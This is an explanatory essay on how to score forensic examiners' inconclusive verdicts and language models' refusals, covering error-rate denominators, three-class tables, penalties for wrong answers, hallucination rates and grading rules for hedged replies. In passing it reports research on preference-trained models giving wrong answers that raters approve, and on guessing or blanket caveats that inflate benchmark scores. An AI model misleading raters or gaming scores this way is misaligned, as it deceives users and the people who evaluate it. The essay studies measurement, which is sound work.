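Guyll and colleagues describe the danger of leaving out inconclusive verdicts as self-selection. A technique that identified all of 100 same-gun pairs would score 100 percent, but so would one that identified a single pair and called the other 99 inconclusive. Their own data contain a milder case. They used two models of pistol and expected one, a Beretta, to be harder because it leaves fewer marks. With inconclusive verdicts included, examiners recognised 87 percent of the same-gun pairs from the Beretta and 99 percent of those from the other pistol. Leaving those verdicts out hid this difference almost completely, because examiners' conclusive verdicts were correct for practically all the same-gun pairs from both pistols.

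According to *How to make better forensic decisions* (2022), an examiner who can answer "inconclusive" uses two thresholds of similarity. The examiner reports an identification above the upper threshold and an elimination below the lower one. The examiner calls the cases in between inconclusive, where a definite verdict would most often be wrong.

### Arguments over how to score them

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which reviewed forensic methods in 2016, suggested leaving inconclusive verdicts out of error rates. Many studies instead kept them in the denominator without counting them as errors, which produces lower error rates. The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich objected to both practices in 2020. An inconclusive verdict is a judgement that the marks are too poor to support a conclusion, and they argued that this judgement can be wrong. An examiner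 who reports "inconclusive" when the marks are good enough has made an error, but neither practice would count it as one. Epstein (2020), a journalist, described how counting inconclusive verdicts as correct gave an error rate of zero even though experts disagreed about the same casings.

Dror and Scurich proposed that a panel of independent experts, or the consensus of the examiners in a study, should settle which pairs deserve an inconclusive verdict. Guyll and colleagues object that panels may disagree with each other, and with themselves over time. They also point out that if a panel ruled a pair too poor to judge, an examiner who had correctly said that different guns were involved would be marked wrong.

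In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) continue the case against leaving answers out, using a 2023 commercial proficiency test. Three of the test's bullets came from one gun and the reference bullet from another, so the right verdict on all three was elimination. Examiners gave 840 verdicts on these bullets: 161 identifications, 272 eliminations and 407 inconclusives.

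The false positive rate is 19 percent with inconclusive verdicts in the denominator. Without them it is 37 percent by the published counts, although Scurich and Albright put it at up to 35 percent. If every inconclusive verdict counted as an error, the examiners would have been wrong 68 percent of the time. The test provider had accepted both elimination and "inconclusive" as correct. Leaving out the inconclusive verdicts makes the examiners look worse here, as it generally does with false positive rates, because it shrinks the denominator without changing the number of false positives.

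A later inquiry by the examiners' professional association found that one participant had planned to report "inconclusive" but gave the nearest definite conclusion instead, wrongly believing that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive verdicts. Similarly, a model that learns not to refuse makes more errors without any loss of knowledge.

In one study, 86 document examiners made 3,713 decisions about handwriting samples by different writers and wrongly declared a match in 114 of them, a rate of 3.1 percent. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the study had in effect counted inconclusive decisions as correct by keeping them in the denominator, and that the rate should be 114 of 3,166, or 3.6 percent. *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) answered that an inconclusive decision does not count as correct, because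 it adds nothing to the rates of correct decisions. The researchers had also published the rate that Kukucka preferred, among several others.

Their reply is sound as long as readers see both kinds of rate. A reader who sees only the 3.1 percent will probably assume the examiners got the other 96.9 percent right.

### Recalculating the published error rates

Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, re-examined how the best-known firearms studies had calculated their error rates. CSAFE, the research centre that funded the work, lists three treatments in its summary of the same title: leaving inconclusive verdicts out, counting them as correct and counting them as incorrect. Hofmann and colleagues rejected the first. They thought that counting the verdicts as correct was useful for assessing individual examiners, and that counting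 them as incorrect showed how often the whole process fails to give the right answer. These process errors were more common than examiner errors. They also proposed a fourth treatment, which counts an inconclusive verdict as an elimination because neither verdict ties a suspect's gun to the crime.

By Guyll and colleagues' counts, this fourth treatment would score examiners as right on 99.4 percent of the different-gun pairs, compared with 63.5 percent when inconclusive verdicts earn no credit. It would score them as wrong on 6.6 percent of the same-gun pairs.

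In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) applied the first three treatments to a large fingerprint study and a large bullet study. The table gives the resulting error rates. It divides the bullet examiners by whether they ever eliminated a pair based on a gun's individual marks, because some laboratories forbid this when the examiner does not have the gun.

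| Pairs in the study | Inconclusive verdicts left out | Counted as correct | Counted as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same source | 14.2% | 7.5% | 55% |
| Fingerprints, different sources | 0.2% | 0.1% | 21% |
| Bullets, different guns, examiners who made such eliminations | 1.8% | 0.8% | 58% |
| Bullets, different guns, examiners who made none | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |

The examiners in the last row are an extreme case of selection. They either reported an identification or declined to decide, so their only conclusive verdicts on different-gun pairs were false identifications. These made up 0.4 percent of the total, but leaving out the rest gives an error rate of 100 percent. A rate on attempted questions can therefore mislead badly when there are very few attempts, and readers can't detect the problem without the number of attempts.

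### Publishing every count, or dividing the blame

In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the argument by separating whether a verdict is correct from whether it is appropriate. They work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology but were giving their own views. They hold that an inconclusive verdict is neither correct nor incorrect, because the examiner makes no claim about where the items came from. It can still be appropriate or inappropriate, depending on whether the examiner followed the method's criteria for reaching a conclusion.

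They argue that error rates alone cannot describe a method with three possible verdicts. A method that always returns "inconclusive" has no false positives or false negatives, just like a method that is always right. They recommend publishing how often each verdict occurs for each true state, as in the table of Guyll and colleagues' results. They also compare two invented methods whose error rates are both 1 percent. One returns "inconclusive" for 10 percent of same-source pairs and 40 percent of different-source pairs, and the other does the reverse. An inconclusive verdict is therefore evidence of different sources if it comes from the first method, but of the same source if it comes from the second.

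For a study of raters, the equivalent is to report the number of correct replies, incorrect replies and refusals, and how many of each the raters approved. Readers can then calculate the rates with or without refusals.

Luby and Kadane still wanted a summary figure, and they looked for a way to avoid treating all inconclusive verdicts alike. Imagine a test in which a quarter of the verdicts are inconclusive. If two of eight examiners gave nothing else and the other six gave none, the examiners explain the pattern. If all eight called the same one of four pairs inconclusive, the pair explains it. To place real studies between these extremes, they calculated

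examiner share = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items),

where the variances are those of the inconclusive rates. Because examiners had seen different sets of items, they also estimated the variances with a statistical model from standardised testing, which gives each examiner a tendency to reach conclusions and each item a level of ease.

For different-source pairs, the model attributed to the examiners 20 percent of the inconclusive verdicts on fingerprints and, among examiners who made eliminations, 87 percent of those on bullets. Luby and Kadane then counted these shares as failures. This gave a "failure rate" of 4.2 percent for fingerprints, compared with a reported error rate of 0.1 percent, and 50.7 percent for bullets, compared with 0.8 percent.

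*‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, a 2026 commentary by Biedermann, welcomes the analysis of patterns but questions the failure rate. In his view, an inconclusive verdict is an abstention and leaves nothing to compare with the truth. He asks how a fraction of these verdicts can count as errors across a whole study if no single one can be an error. He also objects to calling an item inconclusive, because items are only more or less difficult and "inconclusive" describes the examiner's verdict. The second objection is mostly about wording, but the first is serious. The examiner share measures how much examiners differ in their willingness to commit themselves, but it can't show which of them is right to hold back.

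The same division would be informative for language models. Cheng and colleagues gave 15 models the same questions in a memory benchmark, and refusal rates ranged from 1.4 to 67.6 percent. Much of the refusing must therefore depend on the model rather than the question. To calculate the shares, researchers would need each model's reply to each question.

### When the examiner is like the model and when like the rater

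In a firearms study, the same person decides whether to commit to a verdict and makes the errors. But in a study of preference training, the model decides whether to answer and the rater decides whether to approve. The forensic arguments therefore apply differently to accuracy and to false positives.

Forensic examiners and models can both raise their accuracy on the cases they attempt by skipping the hard ones. The drop from 99.1 to 63.5 percent in Guyll and colleagues' study has the same cause as the gap between GPT-5-mini's 49.6 and 16.0 percent. The forensic argument against relying only on conclusive verdicts therefore applies fully to models.

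For false positives, an examiner who declares a match between bullets from different guns is like a rater who approves a wrong answer, since both have accepted something false. An inconclusive verdict then corresponds to a rater's "unsure". An examiner who reports "inconclusive" on a different-gun pair could have made a false identification and didn't, which is a good reason to keep the verdict in the denominator. Wen and colleagues did the equivalent when they counted "unsure" as a failure to approve. If they had dropped those verdicts, their false positive rates would have risen, as the rate in the 2023 bullet test does when inconclusives are dropped. A model's refusal has no such counterpart and gives the rater no wrong answer to approve, so the reason for keeping inconclusive verdicts doesn't apply to it.

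The forensic comparison thus does not weaken the case for removing refusals from the false positive rate, except that the questions are selected differently. In a firearms test, the researchers choose the pairs that every examiner must compare, whereas in a study of raters, the model's refusals help determine which errors the raters see, and training can change that selection.

Dror and Scurich demand to know whether an abstention was justified, and this is easier to find out for a model than for an examiner. Researchers can tell the model to guess on the questions it refused, as Kalai and colleagues did, and check the guesses against the answer key. If the guesses are no better than chance, the refusals were justified, but if most are correct, the model refused questions it could have answered.

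## Giving refusals a category or a score of their own

Counting refusals as incorrect mixes them up with false answers, and leaving them out hides how many there were. Giving refusals their own class, alongside correct and incorrect answers, avoids both problems. Anyone who needs a single score can then assign points to each of the three classes.

### Three labels for four million replies

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) labelled replies this way in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the open scientific collaboration BigScience. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and doing small office jobs such as alphabetizing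 a list of drugs. Each question came in 15 wordings. This produced about 4.2 million replies, too many to read, so the researchers wrote pattern-matching rules to sort them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant class covers admissions of ignorance, refusals on ethical grounds, and text that doesn't amount to an answer.

Developers had trained 17 of the models only to continue text (the raw models) and had tuned the other 15 to follow instructions, nine of them with human feedback. The tuned models gave more correct answers than the raw ones, but they also gave many more incorrect answers, because they avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance had almost disappeared by GPT-4. Model size can't explain these differences, since the LLaMA and BLOOM families include nine pairs of raw and tuned models with the same size and initial training data. Errors became more common as questions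 got harder, but avoidance mostly didn't, so it wasn't concentrated on the questions where it would have helped.

Most of the raw models' avoidant replies couldn't be interpreted as answers, so they don't show that the raw models were more cautious. Tuning replaced much of this useless output with wrong answers, and admissions of ignorance made up a larger share of the avoidant replies that remained. Users are still worse off in one respect, because many people believe a plausible wrong answer when they would have dismissed gibberish.

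Zhou and colleagues checked that last point with a human study. They asked online participants, most without expertise in the subjects, to mark model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to choose "unsure". Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions that people can recognise as difficult. Missed errors were rare only for easy additions and a somewhat wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. The researchers grouped these results by question difficulty and did not compare them before and after tuning. The results are good evidence that people miss many of the errors that replaced avoidance, but they don't show whether tuning made a typical error more convincing.

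### Nine cells and six kinds of mistake

When the ground truth and the rater both use three classes, the table of verdicts has nine cells.

| Ground truth | Rater marks "correct" | Rater marks "incorrect" | Rater marks "refused" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agreement | Rejects a right answer | Takes a right answer for a refusal |
| Incorrect | Accepts a wrong answer | Agreement | Takes a wrong answer for a refusal |
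| Refused | Takes a refusal for a right answer | Takes a refusal for a wrong answer | Agreement |

In a four-cell table, a rater can make only two kinds of mistake, false positives and false negatives. Giving refusals a class of their own raises the number to six and makes "false positive" ambiguous. The term could cover only incorrect answers marked as correct, or it could also cover refusals marked as correct. The denominator of the false positive rate could be the incorrect answers alone or the incorrect answers and refusals together. Agreement also depends on the number of classes. A rater who marks "I don't know" as incorrect agrees with the ground truth if refusals count as incorrect, but makes a mistake if refusals have their own class.

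Zhou and colleagues warn that terms such as false positive, sensitivity and precision don't extend easily to three outcomes. They instead name each mistake by its cell in the table, such as "incorrect-to-correct". Adding "unsure" as a fourth verdict expands the table to twelve cells.

In a study of misleading answers, the most important cell is the number of incorrect answers that raters marked correct. Dividing that count by the total number of incorrect answers gives the false positive rate on attempted questions. A table with separate rows for correct answers, incorrect answers and refusals keeps this rate apart from the approval rate for refusals, and anyone who prefers to count refusals as incorrect can still add the last two rows together.

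### Two ways to group three classes

Grouping incorrect answers with refusals gives ordinary accuracy, which suits someone who wants answers regardless of the harm errors do. Zhou and colleagues also group correct answers with refusals as "prudent" and count only incorrect answers as failures. This suits someone whose priority is to avoid being told something false, though a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything.

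A third measure leaves out the correct answers. With W incorrect answers and R refusals,

share of failures that are wrong answers = W / (W + R),

or i / (a + i) in the notation of Zhou and colleagues, who call it "ultracrepidarianism", after an old word for giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. It measures what a model does when it doesn't produce the right answer: does it say something false, or decline?

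In the invented data set, with hedged and partly correct replies counted as incorrect, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80/200 (40%) | 80/200 (40%) |
| Correct or refused | 140/200 (70%) | 90/200 (45%) |
| Incorrect | 60/200 (30%) | 110/200 (55%) |
| Share of failures that are wrong answers | 60/120 (50%) | 110/120 (91.7%) |

Accuracy does not reflect the change at all, but each of the other measures does. The last measure is 1 − r, the weight on errors in the earlier formula for how refusals dilute the false positive rate.

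Models released since 2023 don't all follow the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found. The SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues show that wrong answers made up 97 percent of o4-mini's failures but only 25 percent of GPT-5-mini's, although OpenAI released both models in 2025. Prompting GPT-5-mini to make its best guess raised its figure to 98 percent. The measure therefore depends on the instruction as well as the model, so researchers who compare two versions of a model have to give both the same instruction.

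### Reading a "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, reports the same share as a headline figure under a more alarming name, the "hallucination rate", on its benchmark of factual questions, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by all replies that aren't correct (incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted). It also reports accuracy and a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

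In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. The difference means it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was about 69 percent, because those wrong answers are divided by the 32 percent of questions it didn't answer correctly. A reader who takes that rate for a share of all questions will think the model is wrong about three times as often as it is. The accuracy and the hallucination rate can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100 percent.

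*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes this mistake. It explains the rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers" but then reports 54 percent accuracy and an 88 percent rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The model's net score of 13 implies that about 41 percent of its answers were wrong, not 88 percent.

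The table compares these two models with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score in November. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of failures | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (earlier version of the test) | 54% | about 41% | 88% | 13 |

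A model can get a low rate without knowing much. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declines nearly every question it can't answer. A model can also have a higher rate than another while making fewer errors. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues got fewer wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro than from GPT-5, but Gemini almost never declined, so wrong answers made up about 97 percent of its failures and about 86 percent of GPT-5's.

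The rate is easiest to interpret when accuracy holds steady. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent, compared with 92 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The newer model failed no more often than the older one, and a much smaller share of its failures were wrong answers, so it must have given far fewer wrong answers.

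Partial answers complicate the definition because they count in the denominator but not the numerator. Under this rule, the share in the invented data set would rise from 33.3 to 66.7 percent instead of from 50 to 91.7 percent.

### When the rater declines to decide

Raters can also decline to commit themselves, and researchers need a rule for that too. Suppose raters see W wrong answers, approve w of them and are unsure about u. There are three obvious ways to calculate the false positive rate:

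- Counting "unsure" as disapproval gives w / W.
- Dropping the unsure verdicts gives w / (W − u).
- Counting each unsure verdict as half an approval gives (w + u/2) / W.

The first rule, which Wen and colleagues used, always gives the lowest figure. It suits measuring whether people come to believe something false, since an unsure rater has not accepted the answer. But an unsure rater hasn't caught the error either, and may have to act on the answer anyway. Counting an unsure rater as half an approval treats them as if they would decide by tossing a coin.

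To see how much this matters, suppose that raters in the invented data set are unsure about half of the hedged answers, besides approving 30 percent of them as before, and are never unsure about anything else. That makes 10 unsure verdicts before training and 5 afterwards. With refusals left out, the false positive rates are:

| Treatment of "unsure" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 28/60 (46.7%) | 56/110 (50.9%) |
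| Dropped | 28/50 (56.0%) | 56/105 (53.3%) |
| Half an approval | 33/60 (55.0%) | 58.5/110 (53.2%) |

Raters appear to have become slightly easier to fool under the first rule, but harder to fool under the other two. Yet they treat each kind of answer the same way throughout. The trained model hedges less, so fewer of its errors leave raters undecided.

Wen and colleagues saw something similar in their control experiment, which rewarded the model for true correctness. In the reading task, this reward depended only on picking the right option, so it didn't encourage good arguments. The model's arguments were generally unconvincing and led raters to choose "unsure". Those verdicts counted as disapproval, which lowered the model's false positive rate. Dropping them would raise that rate and narrow the contrast with the models trained on imitations of human judgement. The contrast may well survive,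 but part of it comes from raters who couldn't tell whether an answer was right, whom a reader could easily mistake for raters who had spotted an error.

The pay scheme also affects how many people choose "unsure". In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct verdict at 75 percent confidence, $2 for either "unsure" or a wrong verdict at 75 percent confidence, and $1 for a wrong verdict at full confidence. A rater with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 from a fully confident guess, compared with $2 for "unsure". The researchers designed the scheme to discourage "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities. Right-or-wrong benchmarks give models the same incentive to guess. A study with different pay might have recorded many more unsure verdicts, and the choice between the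 three rules would then have mattered more.

Reducing five levels of confidence to approval or disapproval also hides how confident the raters were. After the model's preference training, raters in the reading task approved more wrong answers with full confidence. In the programming task, most of the additional mistaken approvals were made at 75 percent confidence, perhaps because the raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

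### Points for answering, points off for errors

Counting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately doesn't always show which of two models is better. If one gives more correct answers and the other gives fewer wrong ones, the choice depends on how many correct answers a wrong one cancels out. People who have to pick a model, or rank fifty of them, need to decide how many and combine the three counts into a single score.

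The usual scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −L for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × L

points for giving it, and 0 for declining. Answering is worthwhile when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Call this threshold t. Solving for L gives

L = t / (1 − t).

A designer can thus choose how confident a model should be before it answers and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. A threshold of 50 percent requires a penalty of 1, 75 percent a penalty of 3, and 90 percent a penalty of 9. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold. A penalty of 2 makes guessing worthwhile from 67 percent upwards, and their 2026 article in *Nature* gives the correct figure of 3.

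The idea is older than language models. Kalai and colleagues mention India's entrance examinations for engineering and medicine, and earlier versions of the American SAT, as tests that deducted marks for wrong answers. An examiner can get the same effect by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t / (1 − t), so the two versions rank every set of replies identically.

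The invented data set gives these scores per question, again with hedged and partly correct replies counted as incorrect.

| Threshold | Penalty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.50 | −1.25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.30 | −4.55 |

At a threshold of 0.5, for example, the score before training is (80 − 60) / 200 and the score afterwards is (80 − 110) / 200. A negative score means that the model would have done better to refuse every question. The reason becomes clear when the score is written as

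score = share of questions attempted × (accuracy on attempted questions − t) / (1 − t).

The score's sign depends only on whether accuracy on attempted questions is above the threshold. Before training, that accuracy is 57.1 percent, which is above a threshold of 0.5 but below one of 0.75. After training, it is 42.1 percent, which is below both. Unlike accuracy on attempted questions, the score is multiplied by the share of questions attempted, so a model that answers three easy questions and declines the rest gets little credit.

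The net score for AA-Omniscience is this rule at a threshold of 0.5, multiplied by 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. The test is now one of nine in the company's main index of model intelligence, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

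None of these scores involves the raters. A study of raters could apply the same points to the answers they approve, with 1 for an approved correct answer, −L for an approved wrong answer and 0 for everything else. With a penalty of 1, the score in the invented data set falls from (72 − 28) / 200, or 0.22, to (72 − 56) / 200, or 0.08. The score roughly measures how useful the raters' approval is to someone who relies on it. It falls because the trained model produces more errors for the raters to approve, so it shouldn't be used to measure their judgement.

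### Stating the penalty in the question

If a test deducts points for errors without mentioning the penalty, the model has no information about how cautious to be, and a developer whose model was too cautious or not cautious enough can complain that the penalty was arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that each question should state the confidence threshold for answering and the points. The model can then use the scoring rule to decide when to guess, and the particular threshold matters less when it is stated in advance. They also wanted existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because developers already compete on those and tend to neglect special tests for hallucination.

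The *Nature* article calls this an "open rubric", and Kalai and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know which way of scoring would lead a developer to adopt a method that reduces false answers. They used the consistency check, in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. This check had lowered all four models' accuracy. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

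| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 and 0.61 | 0.43 and 0.52 | 0.71 and 0.73 | 0.46 and 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 and 0.42 | 0.05 and 0.28 | 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.18 and 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 and 0.36 | 0.02 and 0.21 | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.22 and 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 and 0.34 | 0.07 and 0.14 | 0.46 and 0.47 | 0.14 and 0.17 |

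The check makes every model look worse when there is no penalty or stated rule, but better when the rule is stated, including at penalties of 3 and 9. Telling the models about a penalty of 1 also raised their scores without the check (Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22), so they made at least some use of the information.

Two details weaken the argument for stating the rule. First, with a penalty of 1, the check helps all four models even when the rule is not stated, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the verdict. Second, the researchers used a different check in the condition with a stated rule and no penalty. Because the prompt told the models never to decline, the second step picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so it is unsurprising that accuracy did not fall. The experiment shows that a developer can adapt the technique to the rule stated in the test, which is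 a more modest result than the same technique helping under every rule.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the penalty for an error. Refusing every question would have given them a higher score.

Kalai and colleagues concede that tests are closer to ordinary use when they don't state how sure a model should be before answering, because people rarely tell an assistant this. A model that declines to answer when a prompt states a penalty for errors may still guess confidently when a user's question doesn't mention one, and raters usually see questions of the second kind.

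### Objections to three classes and to any penalty

The most obvious complaint is that three classes are too few. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme "a false trichotomy" because it ignores how large an error is and how much doubt a reply expresses. A date that is off by two years counts the same as one that is off by two centuries. A model can also express doubt without refusing, by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant. They defend three classes only as an improvement on two, because the third at least allows for "I don't know".

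Once refusals have their own category, it can be unclear whether an answer belongs there or with the incorrect answers. Zhou and colleagues list hedging among the behaviours that other researchers call avoidance. In the invented data set, if hedged answers count as incorrect, incorrect answers make up 50 percent of failures before training and 91.7 percent afterwards. If hedged answers count as refusals, those shares fall to 33.3 and 83.3 percent.

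More classes also mean fewer replies in each. Zhou and colleagues could fill their classes easily because a program labelled the replies, but human verdicts cost money, and studies of raters often have only a few hundred. In the invented data set, the raters approve one of the trained model's ten refusals. The approval rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 45 percent, which is too wide to show whether raters had changed how they treat refusals. Nine cells for each version of the model, or twelve with "unsure", would leave many cells with a handful of replies or none.

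Points avoid that problem by adding everything up, but someone has to decide how bad an error is. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm an error does, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They point out in *Nature* that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

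Sometimes the choice of penalty hardly matters. In the invented data set, the number of correct answers stays the same, so any penalty above zero makes the trained model look worse. On SimpleQA with no stated rule, GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points, and few people would set it lower. The choice matters more for the two leading models on AA-Omniscience. Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Claude scores higher if the penalty is less than roughly half a point, and otherwise Gemini does. A student who checks every answer in a textbook and a pharmacist who can't check at all could reasonably choose different penalties and so disagree about which model is better.

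## Whether a caveat changes what was answered

Many replies partly answer and partly decline, for example by naming a year and warning that it may be wrong. Scoring with a penalty for wrong answers means treating each reply as one or the other, so the scorer has to decide whether the warning changes the reply's class.

Caveats come in at least five kinds. Here is each one as a reply to the question of when the Brooklyn Bridge opened, which was in 1883:

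- A doubtful but definite answer: "I think it was 1885, though I may be misremembering." The model commits to one year, so the answer key can settle whether it is right.
- Several candidates at once: "It was 1883, or possibly 1885." One of the years is right, but the reader still has to choose.
- An answer too vague to check: "It opened after many years of construction." This is true, but it gives no year to compare with the key.
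- A refusal padded with related facts: "I don't know the year, but it connects Manhattan and Brooklyn." The extra facts can make the reply look like an answer.
- A routine disclaimer: "It opened in 1883. I can make mistakes, so please check important information." The model would add the same sentence to any reply, so it carries no information about this particular year.

The hedged row of the invented data set contains only doubtful but definite answers, all of them wrong.

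### Grading instructions that disagree

In most recent studies, a language model grades the answers, and the researchers set the coding rule in its instructions. Three sets of instructions from 2026 treat caveats differently.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of getting a model to decline questions it would get wrong. Its grader must count a wrong statement as incorrect even if the model introduces it with a phrase such as "I think". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which studies how models put their confidence into words, tells the grader to ignore all such wording and to treat even a random guess as an attempt. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to store new information in a model and uses SimpleQA to check that the model kept its older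 knowledge. Its grader counts a reply as not attempted if it is too vague to make a factual claim.

| Reply | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Yeh and colleagues | *Cortex* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it was 1885, though I may be misremembering." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "It was 1883, or possibly 1885." | Incorrect | Probably correct | Incorrect |
| "It opened after many years of construction." | Incorrect | Incorrect | Not attempted |
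| "I don't know the year, but it connects Manhattan and Brooklyn." | Abstention | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "It opened in 1883. I can make mistakes, so please check important information." | Correct | Correct | Correct |

These grades follow from the wording of the instructions, which a grading model might apply differently. The graders disagree on the pair of years because Yeh and colleagues accept any answer that "covers" the correct one, as a list containing 1883 arguably does, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues give a similar string of guesses as an example of an incorrect answer.

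The padded refusal gets the same treatment everywhere only because its facts are true. If the model had written that the bridge connects Manhattan and Queens, Zhang, Wang and colleagues would count the reply as incorrect. In one of their examples of an incorrect answer, the model says it doesn't know the names of Barack Obama's children but gets the number of children wrong. Yeh and colleagues, however, forbid the grader to mark an abstention as incorrect. Under the *Cortex* instructions, the reply would fit two grades, because it contains both a false claim and an admission of ignorance.

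Hedged answers that are right cause a different problem. Yeh and colleagues would accept "I think it was 1883, though I may be misremembering", and the *Cortex* grader should too. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't allow hedging or guessing in a correct answer, and neither of their other two grades fits this reply. Under their rule, a right answer may lose credit because of a caveat, even though a caveat can't excuse a wrong answer. The instructions for *SealQA* (2025), a benchmark for models that can search the web, are otherwise very similar, but their examples of correct answers include one that names the right children and then expresses doubt.

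In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for the replies whose grades OpenAI's original SimpleQA instructions leave most unclear. They had a model grade each reply ten times, using settings that made its output unusually random, and then read the replies whose grades varied most. They found four recurring patterns, two of which concerned whether the answering model had attempted the question. In one, the reply hedged, pushed back or softly refused. In the other, it described the information as missing or hard to find.

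One of their example questions is how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The answer in the key is seven. The model's answer was that the series doesn't give an exact number, but that he had been there for a very long time. This is partly a refusal and partly a vague answer, but it also includes a definite claim, that the series never gives the number, which is false if the key is right. The random settings exaggerate how often a grader would be inconsistent in normal use, but they show where the instructions are unclear.

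Sometimes the grader never sees the caveat. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ask the model to put one short answer in a marked box and pass only its contents to the grader, so any doubt expressed in the model's reasoning is lost. This makes grading easy. When they compared five grading models with human labels on 300 replies, no grader confused incorrect answers with abstentions more than twice. Replies from an ordinary assistant are much less tidy, so they are probably harder to grade.

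The *Cortex* procedure can even drop the answer and pass only the caveat to the grader. It extracts the marked final answer or, if there isn't one, the last line of the reply that contains text. The model gets the SimpleQA questions without format instructions, so it may not mark its final answer. If it wrote "It opened in 1883" and put a routine disclaimer on a separate line below, the grader would receive only the disclaimer and would presumably mark a correct answer as not attempted.

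### Grading the claim or the whole message

One side of the dispute grades the claim and ignores the caveat, because readers may skip the caveat. Someone who needs a date for an essay may read "I think it was 1885" and write down 1885. Ignoring caveats also removes an easy way to inflate scores. Setting partly correct answers aside, the trained model in the invented data set gets 80 of its 160 answers right. If it added "I may be wrong" to every answer, a rule that credits hedged right answers but leaves out hedged wrong ones would raise its accuracy on attempted questions from 50 to 100 percent. The answers would be no better, and the caveats would not help readers tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

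Others grade the whole message, including the caveat, because "possibly 1885" asserts less than "1885". If an ankle turns out not to be broken, a doctor who said it was possibly broken and ordered an X-ray has not made the same mistake as one who diagnosed a fracture and put the leg in a cast. If a grader treats hedged and unhedged answers alike, a model gains nothing by admitting doubt. And if caveats make raters less likely to approve an answer, training on their approval will discourage the model from admitting doubt.

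Someone who accepts this argument may want to count hedged wrong answers as refusals rather than as incorrect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do this for one of the methods they tested, R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer and then add "I am sure" or "I am unsure". They count every unsure answer as an abstention, following the usual interpretation of the method. That makes sense for a fixed signal that a program can use to withhold the answer. It is harder to justify for "I think", because an assistant's users see it together with the wrong year.

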